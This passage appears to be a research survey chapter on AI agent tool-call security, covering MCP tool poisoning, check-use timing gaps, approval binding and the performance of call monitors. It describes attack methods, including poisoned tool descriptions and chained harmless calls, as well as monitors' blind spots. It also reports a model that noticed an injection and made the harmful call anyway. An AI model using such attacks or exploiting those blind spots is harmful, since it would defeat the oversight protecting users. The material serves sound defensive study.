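Attackers can also write tool descriptions that deliberately deceive the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the whole description, but the user may see only a short name. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, and it can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because the description of one tool can change how the model uses another. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a tool for adding numbers caused the coding assistant Cursor to send emails to the wrong person through a different, trusted server.

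The email tool did what the call specified, and the call's arguments contained the wrong address. The deception happened before the model wrote the call. Someone who compared the recipient with the user's request could have noticed the mismatch if the approval prompt displayed the recipient. Invariant Labs found that Cursor's approval prompt didn't show a call's full input.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) turned this into a benchmark, *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, wrote 1,348 cases in which an added tool had a poisoned description, and gave each model an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the harmful call to one of the legitimate tools. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less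 than 3% of cases.

The most effective attacks, with a 46.7% success rate, changed an argument in a call that the user wanted anyway. Models may overlook the change because the call still uses the right tool for the right purpose. More capable models were often easier to deceive. For example, switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, since a poisoned description is also an instruction.

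Newer results fit that pattern less well. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, with 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that had a clear result.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
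| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. So more capable models aren't automatically more resistant, but a developer can evidently achieve a lot of resistance. The lowest figures may understate the models' vulnerability, because the scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and nobody adapted the attacks to a particular model. In 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it pointed out the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

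Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tool calls, which MCPTox didn't do, and placed a server at the attacker's address to record what arrived. The planted secret reached that server in 255 runs, 2.8% of those with a clear result. This figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 other runs the model called a tool on the attacker's own MCP server. In the experiment, that tool only logged the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

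Using a better model doesn't prevent every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies a system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. In two attacks that exploited how the system registers tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool every time, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. Attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions had mixed results that depended heavily on the model.

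### Remedies for misread tools and for misleading ones

A model that misreads an honest description needs a clearer tool or more information from the user. The designer of delete_records could require calls like this:

```
delete_records(created_before="2026-04-03",
               time_zone="Europe/London",
               scope="project", project_id="P-17",
               preview=true)
```

| Remedy | What it settles | What can still go wrong |
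|---|---|---|
| Enumerated values, such as "own", "project" and "account" | What each scope covers | The model picks the wrong one |
| Explicit units and date formats | How the tool reads a value | The model converts the user's date wrongly |
| Required scope | No hidden default | The model fills in a guess |
| Preview, which lists what the call would delete | Whether the filters work as expected | Nobody reads the list |
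| Clarifying question | What the user meant | The agent doesn't notice the ambiguity |

The preview is probably the most valuable of these for destructive tools, because it depends least on someone foreseeing the misunderstanding. A list of 40,000 records looks wrong to a user who expected 200, whether the cause is the date, the scope or an ignored filter. The experiments above support clearer names and visible schemas, but none measures the effect of enumerated values or previews separately.

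An agent that asks about everything would be tiresome, and users would soon stop reading its questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the tool call. Uncertainty between two readings with probabilities p and 1 − p is commonly measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

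If March and April are equally likely, a clear answer is worth 1 bit. If the user is British and April has a probability of 90%, it is worth only 0.47 bits. But the agent also has to consider what a mistake would cost. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong call > cost of asking,

where p is the probability of the likelier reading. A 10% chance of the wrong month hardly matters in a search, which the user can repeat. It is ample reason to ask before an irreversible deletion. Ji and colleagues' agents, which acted just as readily on production systems, don't seem to have weighed this.

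These remedies do little against a tool whose description is deliberately false, because the attacker who writes the description also writes the schema and can return a reassuring preview. Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full description, controlling the flow of data between servers, and pinning each tool, which means recording a fingerprint of its description and checking that it hasn't changed. Pinning protects users from later changes, but not from a description that was false from the start.

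Automatic scanning helps a little. None of the toolkits that Shaikh and Montaruli examined deliberately checks descriptions for poisoning, so they wrote a simple scanner. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only named a related tool, for example to recommend it for another kind of file. Such references help a model choose between similar tools, so making a description clearer can also cause the scanner to flag it. The researchers reported their findings to four organizations, and none accepted the problem as theirs to fix. LangChain's maintainers, for example, replied that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged.

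Such a scanner isn't designed to catch descriptions that are simply inaccurate, and roughly a tenth of those on public tools are. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes TRUSTDESC, a system that ignores the developer's description and generates a new one from the code. This would help with both careless and malicious developers, as long as the code is available and is the code that actually runs. Users usually can't check either condition for a tool on someone else's server.

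## Calls whose target changes after the check

Suppose an agent is looking for idle servers to shut down.

```
10:00:00   The agent reads that server-7 is idle
10:00:08   The agent requests shut_down(server="server-7")
10:00:10   A monitor approves the call
10:00:11   A colleague starts a job on server-7
10:00:12   The harness runs the call, and the job is lost
```

The model interpreted the tool correctly, the tool's description was accurate, and the monitor's approval was correct when given. The text of the call stayed the same, but its effect had changed by the time it ran, and it destroyed somebody's work. The monitor relied on something the agent had read ten seconds earlier, so the dangerous period began with that reading. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) likewise measures the age of an approval from the observation behind it.

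Write P(u, s) if action u is safe in state s. The call goes wrong when

P(u, s_check) is true and P(u, s_use) is false.

Reading u more carefully can't reveal this, because u is the same in both expressions.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, and were studying it in Unix programs by the 1990s. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the typical case. A privileged program checks a file's path and then opens the same path, but between the two steps an attacker redirects the path to another file, for example with a symbolic link. One remedy, as with Hardy's capabilities, is to use a reference to the file itself instead of its name. Another is to combine the check and the use in a single operation. Only the second would help with server-7, because it is still the same server but is no longer idle.

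### Why agents widen the gap

An ordinary program can act within a millisecond of its check, but an agent may take seconds or longer. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.7 seconds between an agent's check and the call that relied on it in one simulated workplace. Jiang and colleagues give 5 to 15 seconds for a typical reasoning step in a browser agent. Approval can take much longer, because a person may not answer until the next morning. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 production agent systems in a survey rely on some form of approval at run time. Long plans also lengthen the delay, because an agent may list the idle servers in its first step and shut down the last of them in its fiftieth.

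If changes happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one in a gap of length t between the check and the call is 1 − e^(−λt). With an average of one new job an hour on server-7, the chance is 0.3% for a gap of ten seconds, 63% for an hour and nearly 100% overnight.

Attackers can change a call's target deliberately. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents. In one test, the agents were told to buy a ticket only if it was $600 or less, and the web page raised the price from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten failed. When the layout of a page changed, seven agents clicked on the wrong thing. The other three identify items by a reference to the page element rather than by screen position, which is the same approach as the first Unix remedy.

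Shortening the gap between the check and the action doesn't always help much. Shraga and colleagues took five simulators of systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a job dispatcher, and rechecked correct approvals eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct, depending on the simulator. In two of the five, verdicts on proposed actions had changed about as often after one step as after eight, so a faster monitor would have helped little.

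### TOCTOU-Bench

Research on this is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on check-use gaps: the one by Jiang and colleagues, and an earlier one by Lilienthal and Hong that introduced the TOCTOU-Bench benchmark.

Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office environments. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those that need only one call, which left 66. They labeled a task as vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed, and 56 of the 66 were vulnerable. This counts opportunities, since a task qualifies whether or not anyone would change the data between the two calls.

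They tried three defenses on an agent running GPT-4o:

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's request to discourage "check first, act later" | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watch for pairs of tools that could form a check and a use | Caught 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
| Fuse such a pair into one tool | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

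The monitor did badly because it judged the pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request. With all three defenses, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems too low given that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable, unless it counts only what the monitor flagged. That explanation fits the numbers, because 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. The improvement would then be about three fewer flagged tasks.

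The fused tools are the most useful result. They save time because the model no longer interprets the first call's result before making the second, but the tool's own code then has to decide whether to go ahead. Another program can still make a change in the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the service carries out both steps as a single operation.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

If a colleague adds a note to server-7's record, the record changes too, but the shutdown is still safe. A guard that blocks the call after any change will block it needlessly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often different guards do this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They first posted the study in September, using a simulator, and later added tests on a real database.

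The study covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. In one of them, an agent has read that a snapshot of some data passed validation, and wants to promote it. Before the write, one of three things happens:

- validation fails, and the record's version goes from 17 to 18;
- an audit counter goes up, and the version also goes from 17 to 18;
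- somebody writes a note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17.

Only the first makes the promotion unsafe.

In the simulator, three small models proposed 3,456 actions, and the researchers replayed each proposal under every guard. With no guard, 39.3% of the proposals led to unsafe writes. Three guards reduced this to zero. The share of proposals that ended in a safe result was 34.1% with a guard that blocks after any change anywhere, 41.7% with one that blocks after any change to the record, and 73.3% with one that checks whether the safety conditions still hold.

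The second environment used the same operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The researchers scripted the agent's actions and timed a second program's change to fall inside each guard's check-use gap. Each guard faced 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones.

| Guard | How it works | Unsafe writes prevented | Safe writes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Writes without checking | 0% | 0% |
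| Separate recheck | Checks the conditions, then writes | 0% | 0% |
| Global counter | Writes only if nothing anywhere has changed | 100% | 100% |
| Version | Writes only if this record hasn't changed | 100% | 80% |
| Condition | Writes only if the safety conditions still hold | 100% | 0% |
| Serializable transaction | Reads, checks and writes as a unit, and retries after a conflict | 100% | 0% |
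| Row lock | Makes other programs wait while it checks and writes | 100% | 0% |
| Split check | Checks permission in another system, then the other conditions during the write | 80% | 0% |

The version guard's figure is 80% because the researchers made four fifths of the harmless changes to the record itself. In another test, sixteen programs made changes at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. A busy system with many trivial updates would therefore get little work done under this guard.

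The condition guard's perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers defined a change as harmful if it broke the listed conditions, and the guard checks exactly those conditions. It let through all five hazards that they had deliberately left off the list. The version guard stopped three of the five because those changes were to the record itself, but it missed the other two, where the change was in another table. In one of these, a new job started to depend on a file just before the agent deleted it.

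A version check blocks too much but doesn't require anyone to foresee why a change might matter, whereas a condition check lets ordinary work continue only if someone has thought of every condition needed to keep it safe. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* by treating a new version as a reason to recheck the conditions. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund is still valid if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50 or another worker issues a refund first. Their system gave the right result in all 210,000 runs, though these repeat only 15 cases and use conditions written by developers. When they randomly removed the link to the one decisive condition in 10% of unsafe cases, about 10% of all unsafe cases got through.

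### Rechecks, conditional writes and transactions

The simplest remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues added code to one browser agent that watches the page while the model reasons and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and stopped the problem in all 14 test cases. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. However, rotating advertisements on a page can cause needless cancellations.

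A separate recheck prevented none of the unsafe writes in the table, because the other program always made its change just after the check. But when changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. Rechecking therefore protects well against accidental changes, but much less against someone who can time a change or keep trying.

A conditional write closes the gap by sending the condition along with the change. Suppose a scheduler starts jobs only on servers that its database marks as on. Either of these commands could mark server-7 as off:

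```
UPDATE servers SET status = 'off'
WHERE name = 'server-7' AND version = 41;

UPDATE servers SET status = 'off'
WHERE name = 'server-7' AND running_jobs = 0;
```

The first checks the version and the second checks the condition that matters. The database tests and writes in one operation, so a colleague's job can't change the data in between. In the PostgreSQL tests, the version check took a median of 0.10 milliseconds and the condition check 0.19, both negligible compared with the time a model takes.

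The harness has to supply the version number. When Zheng, Long and colleagues used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of the proposals led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini had written a different number from the one it was shown, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. When they used the number the harness had recorded, there were no unsafe writes.

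A transaction lets a database treat several reads and writes as a unit, which a single conditional write may not be able to do. The serializable transactions took a median of 0.68 milliseconds and retried whenever the record had changed. The row locks took 0.52 milliseconds. Neither is practical to hold open while a model reasons or a person considers an approval, because other operations may have to wait or the work may have to restart. The transaction should start after the approval and recheck the conditions.

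Even then, every program that can affect the conditions may have to cooperate. To fix the file deletion, the researchers first made the command check for jobs that depended on the file. This check failed in all 100 trials where another program was adding a new dependency at the same moment. It worked in all 100 once both the command and the other program had to lock the file's record first, and the median time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

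When a call is blocked, the agent also needs a clear explanation. Four small models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the notice reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the notice identified the failed condition and gave the current value.

### Binding an approval to exact content

Approvals need similar care. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent went on to do, and in the other five it remained valid after the facts it was based on had changed. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that an approval for a tool or session can be reused with different arguments, and argues that an approval should cover exactly the action that runs.

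A harness can do this by storing a fingerprint of the approved call and comparing it with the call it is about to run. That blocks a swapped argument but doesn't help with server-7, where the arguments never changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore also ties the approval to the target's revision and state, and allows it to be used only once. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service use up the approval in the same operation that produces the effect, so that nobody can withdraw the approval between the two and have the effect happen anyway.

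The stricter the binding, the more often somebody has to approve again. Expiry times can also reduce performance. In one of Shraga and colleagues' simulators, a fixed deadline lowered the average reward from −960 to −1,200. In the same simulator, a rule that let approvals last longer when conditions were stable and far from the limit prevented all expired approvals without lowering the reward.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that determines what the call does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined 542 changes to software projects, and in 296 of them the approved file stayed the same while other files it depends on changed. Fingerprints only help if they are checked. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not verify that installed plugins matched their pinned versions. Constantin (2026) reports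 that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed this by 21 September, Microsoft had not, and Google would not because it was retiring its product.

### Services without transactions

Many tools act on email, web pages or other companies' systems, where the agent's developer can't start a transaction. Some of the results should still apply there. A change to the target doesn't always make an action unsafe, rechecking just before the call shortens the gap in which the target can change, and the harness should record versions itself. Where a service accepts a condition along with a request, as HTTP's If-Match header allows, a version check can be as reliable as it was in PostgreSQL.

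The zero rates of unsafe writes may not carry over, because they depend on the service checking and acting in one operation. Web pages offer no general way to do that. When one condition is in another system, the likely result is that of the split check in the table, where every withdrawal of permission just after the check went unnoticed. Lyu and colleagues got the same result in all 100 runs of a refund whose limit was stored elsewhere.

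Remote services can also return misleading responses. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists actions that succeed but whose reply never arrives, reads that still show the old state, and requests that only partly take effect. An agent that retries after a missing reply may send a payment twice, and it may make the same mistake even after checking if the check shows the old state.

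Better models don't seem to solve this by themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave the authorization rule to five models, including versions of GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet, and then changed the facts behind an approval. When they weren't notified, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by rereading the data. When notified in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorized effects.

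Some services let an agent reserve a resource before checking it. If the agent closes server-7 to new jobs, confirms that it is idle and then shuts it down, a colleague can't start a job between the check and the shutdown, and the agent doesn't need a transaction. However, the server is unavailable for new jobs during the check, and the agent has to reopen it if it is busy. If a service offers neither transactions nor reservations, a delay before the effect becomes permanent, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, or a trial run in a staged copy can still catch some of the mistakes.

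## How well monitors that read calls perform

Delayed deletions and staged copies limit the harm from a bad call, but many services offer neither. A call monitor can block a bad call before it runs, but it has to decide from text. Researchers have tested several kinds of monitor on thousands of calls, and performance depends heavily on which text the monitor reads.

### What each kind of monitor reads

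| Monitor | What it usually reads | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Tool name and arguments, sometimes a note of an earlier event | Why the agent is making the call |
| Small classifier | Tool name and arguments | The user's request and the earlier calls |
| Language-model judge | The request, earlier calls and results, tool descriptions, the proposed call | The tool's code |
| Sequence monitor | The calls so far, often with their results | The tool's code, and anything missing from the record |

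Fixed rules typically block payments above a set amount, limit the agent to a list of tools, or require the user's approval before any deletion. A small classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can recognize commands that nobody listed. A language-model judge can also assess whether the user asked for the call. A sequence monitor looks for patterns across several calls.

Some harnesses also deliberately withhold text from the monitor. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't read tool outputs, so it can't check where the agent found an account number.

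These monitors normally have no access to what the tool does to the machine. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reviews several trained sequence monitors, all of which work from tool schemas, calls and results. A hidden upload doesn't appear in that record, so tests of these monitors mostly measure how well they judge harm that is visible in the text.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that all use the same model, Gemma 4, but read different parts of the same transcripts. In some transcripts the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others a tool's result contained a prompt injection. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless runs.

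| What the monitor read | What it judged | Recall, split requests | Recall, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Everything so far | The agent's action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Everything so far | The overall intent | 95.6% | Couldn't meet the 10% limit |

Monitors performed better when they read the history and when they were asked the right question. In the prompt injection test, the harmless runs also contained the malicious text, but the agent had ignored it. A monitor that looked for bad intent anywhere in the conversation flagged at least 63% of these runs. The transcripts are artificial, since Gemma 4 also wrote the agent's messages and made up the tools' results.

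### A fast classifier and a slower judge

A language-model judge takes time, so a harness can use a faster classifier to decide which calls to send to the judge. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 11,671 calls that a larger model had written and labeled safe, warning or critical. When the classifier labels a call critical, a judge reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

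They tested this arrangement on 10,007 shell calls, of which 3,181 were harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Some of the classifier's 1,116 false alarms were plain errors, such as flagging a command that lists open files. Others were reasonable given what it could read. Scheduling a recurring job or changing permissions on a shared disk may be routine maintenance or part of an attack, and the classifier would need to see the conversation to tell which.

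The classifier sent 42.9% of calls to the judge, but almost a third of the calls in this test were harmful. In ordinary use, where nearly all calls are harmless, it would send about 16%. The average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would then be around 200 milliseconds.

The perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor consistently recognized one harmful command, because all 3,181 harmful calls carried the same payload, an upload of credentials, in different conversations. The classifier gave this command a score of 0.9969 every time and gave one harmless command 0.9975. A cutoff of 0.99 would have reduced the classifier's false alarms to 5% without missing any harmful calls, while a cutoff of 0.999 would have missed all of them.

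The judges' individual decisions should also be treated with some caution. The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two harmful calls whose subject resembled the user's request, so adding it made detection slightly worse. When the two Qwen judges reviewed every call without the classifier, they had similar false-positive rates, 7.4% and 6.4%, but both flagged only about 14% of the harmless calls that either one flagged. Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked one call but cited a destination that wasn't in it. A person reviewing blocked calls should check the call itself and not rely on the monitor's explanation.

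### StepGuard

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained StepGuard, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every call. It reads the user's request, the earlier calls and results, the list of tools and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis and a verdict of safe or unsafe.

StepGuard's training examples come from groups of simulated runs. A larger model first writes a run in which the agent does something unsafe at a chosen step, for instance obeying an instruction hidden in a tool's result. It then rewrites the run from that step twice, once with the agent refusing and once with it finding a safe way to continue. Another run in the group uses the same tools for an ordinary task. StepGuard therefore can't do well in training just by treating certain tools or suspicious text as unsafe.

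After training on 3,000 examples, the model still blocked too much. It classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. A second round of training on 4,000 more examples gave extra weight to whichever group the model was getting wrong more often. This raised its accuracy on safe cases to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe cases to 86.4%.

On a benchmark of single calls with prompt injections, StepGuard was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the much larger GPT-5.4. On a benchmark of harmful user requests, StepGuard scored 73.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.8%. Accuracy can be misleading when most calls are safe, as they are in the prompt injection benchmark. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen conversations, scored 71.1% on that benchmark while catching essentially none of the unsafe calls.

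The researchers also used StepGuard to check a working agent's calls. When StepGuard flagged a call as unsafe, the harness blocked it and prompted the agent to reconsider.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks or harm score | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 25.1 → 1.2 | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection, more open-ended tasks) | 21.2 → 9.3 | 73.3% → 66.7% |
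| AgentHarm (harmful user requests) | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The paper's summary reports that StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and the task completion rate by 2.8 percentage points. These averages cover only AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, the completion rate fell by 18 points, too much for most uses. Checking a call took about 0.6 seconds, or 7% of the total time on AgentDojo tasks.

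StepGuard's training probably explains part of the difference, since a monitor of this kind does best on the types of harm it was trained on. The researchers drew its training examples from a pool in which 63% were prompt injections hidden in outside content. When they added 1,000 examples of harmful requests, accuracy on the harmful-request benchmark rose by 8.3 points.

Zheng and colleagues read all 575 of StepGuard's errors on five benchmarks and gave each a main cause.

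| False alarms (307) | Cases | Misses (268) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | Malicious intent overlooked | 53 |
| Suspicious text that the agent handled safely | 79 | Misunderstood tool semantics or malicious tool use | 47 |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a danger | 64 | Violation of authorization or privacy | 47 |
| Authorized action or broad scope | 15 | Risk that built up over several steps | 47 |
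| Other | 15 | Prompt injection that depended on context | 44 |
| | | Harmful content | 18 |
| | | Other | 12 |

Of the misses, 17.5% involved a misunderstood tool or malicious tool use. This is the category closest to a mismatch between a call and its effect, but it also includes cases where the tool did what it appeared to do and the agent misused it. Based on each benchmark's size and StepGuard's accuracy on it, roughly three quarters of the errors came from judging finished runs, which is a different task from judging a proposed call. The 17.5% also depends on how many such cases the benchmarks contain, so it doesn't measure how often StepGuard would miss a misleading tool in practice.

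StepGuard raises many false alarms about sensitive tools because, despite its training, it still treats some tools as suspicious whatever the agent does with them. On 100 hand-labeled recorded runs from another source, it recognized 88% of the unsafe runs but also flagged 24% of the safe ones.

### Catching an agent's own mistakes

Monitors can also be useful when nobody is attacking. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 simulated tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. It sorted the failures into five types, shown here for Claude Opus 4.5 in one agent framework.

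| Failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Creates an event without checking for conflicts | 45.8% |
| Repeated call | Makes the same unsuitable call again and expects a different result | 22.3% |
| Invalid or missing parameter | Writes a date in the wrong format | 15.4% |
| Wrong tool | Looks for free slots when it should look for conflicts | 15.3% |
| Wrong order | Cancels an order before checking whether it can be canceled | 1.2% |

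One of the three guardrails in the study looks for skipped steps, because a monitor that only approves or blocks calls can't do anything about a call the agent never makes. The other two check the arguments and look for unnecessary calls. All three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads the conversation, the tools and the proposed calls, although Naik and colleagues describe the guardrails as rule-based. If a guardrail flags a problem, the agent gets an explanation and can retry up to twice before the harness blocks the call.

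Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 tasks and failed 151. With guardrails, it completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed, but failed 2 it had completed. This is a modest improvement. Explaining the problem to the agent probably disrupts its work less than blocking the call.

The paper reports those 2 tasks as a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but this excludes needless objections that the agent handled successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a guardrail in the study and also helped write the tasks and scored the results, so as scorer it may have missed the same mistakes it missed as guardrail. Its scores agreed with those of human scorers in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Only 182 of the tasks contain tampered tool results, and many of those have errors or missing data instead of attacks, so the study provides little evidence of how the guardrails would handle an attacker.

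### Harmful sequences of harmless calls

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, give an example in which a user asks an agent for three pieces of housekeeping:

1. Compress an important document into an archive.
2. Delete the original, since the archive contains a copy.
3. Delete all archives to free up space.

Each request is ordinary, but together they destroy the only copy of the document. A rule that checks one call at a time would have to block archive deletions in general, including the many harmless ones.

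The researchers generated 483 chains of this kind and gave each model a made-up history in which it had already carried out all but the last step. Attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight models, with up to three attempts at that step. The models, which include GPT-4.1, are old, so the rate may be lower for current ones.

A rule that checks each tool call separately can miss an attack that depends on where an argument came from. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent sends the money to an account that the supplier has used before. In the attacked run, the agent sends it to an account that appears only in a malicious email. Both runs use the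 same three tools in the same order, and the transfer alone doesn't reveal which account is the attacker's, so a monitor has to track where the account number came from.

To find out how well rules could use such history, the researchers replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through a program that checks rules about sequences. They did not run an agent. One of their five general rules was

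□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". It requires an earlier approval for every destructive action. The other four apply the same condition to payments, sending data out, disabling protections and changing settings or devices.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
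| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

In practice, these rules hardly used history. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type and worked no better than a list of risky tool names would have. In the banking tasks, they fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and in 79.2% of harmless runs.

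A more specific rule allows a transfer only if the account appeared earlier as a sender or recipient. It flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for the general rule about payments, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample of 25 is small, but in 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, since it flags only what the general rule would also flag. It will still flag the first payment to any new supplier.

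Results from customer service tasks also suggest that monitors miss violations that depend on history. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested Progent, a rule-based guard, and ToolSafe, a model-based one. Of the rule-breaking calls that still ran, 36 of 41 with Progent and 24 of 28 with ToolSafe broke rules about order or the current state. In one typical violation, the agent changed a customer's line before identifying the customer.

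### False alarms when harm is rare

Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks designed to study it. When misuse is rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor would flag about 9 harmful calls and 500 harmless ones.

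| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless calls | About 500 | About 9,490 |

The monitor catches 9 harmful calls, misses 1 and raises about 500 false alarms, so less than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share π of calls is harmful, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Even perfect recall would add only one real alarm. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless call in 1,100, for half of the alarms to be real.

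The SilentCall monitor's alarms would be much less reliable if harmful calls were rare. In its test, with Qwen3.5-2B as judge, it raised 3,181 real alarms and about 118 false ones, so 96% of its alarms were real. If 10 calls in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce 10 real alarms and about 173 false ones, so only 5% would be real.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the harness does next. An agent that finds another way to do the job may lose only a few seconds. But a person who has to answer 500 unnecessary prompts will probably stop reading them, and may then approve the 9 harmful calls too.

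### Why the published scores can't be ranked

These studies all report how often a monitor interferes with harmless work, but they count different things.

| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 1.73% | Harmless shell calls that the monitor flagged |
| Kekatos and colleagues | 29.3% | Harmless runs in which at least one rule fired |
| Naik and colleagues | 0.5% | Successful tasks that failed with guardrails on |
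| Zheng and colleagues | 24% | Safe, hand-labeled runs that StepGuard judged unsafe |
| Pramod and colleagues | 10% | A limit on flagged harmless runs that the researchers chose |

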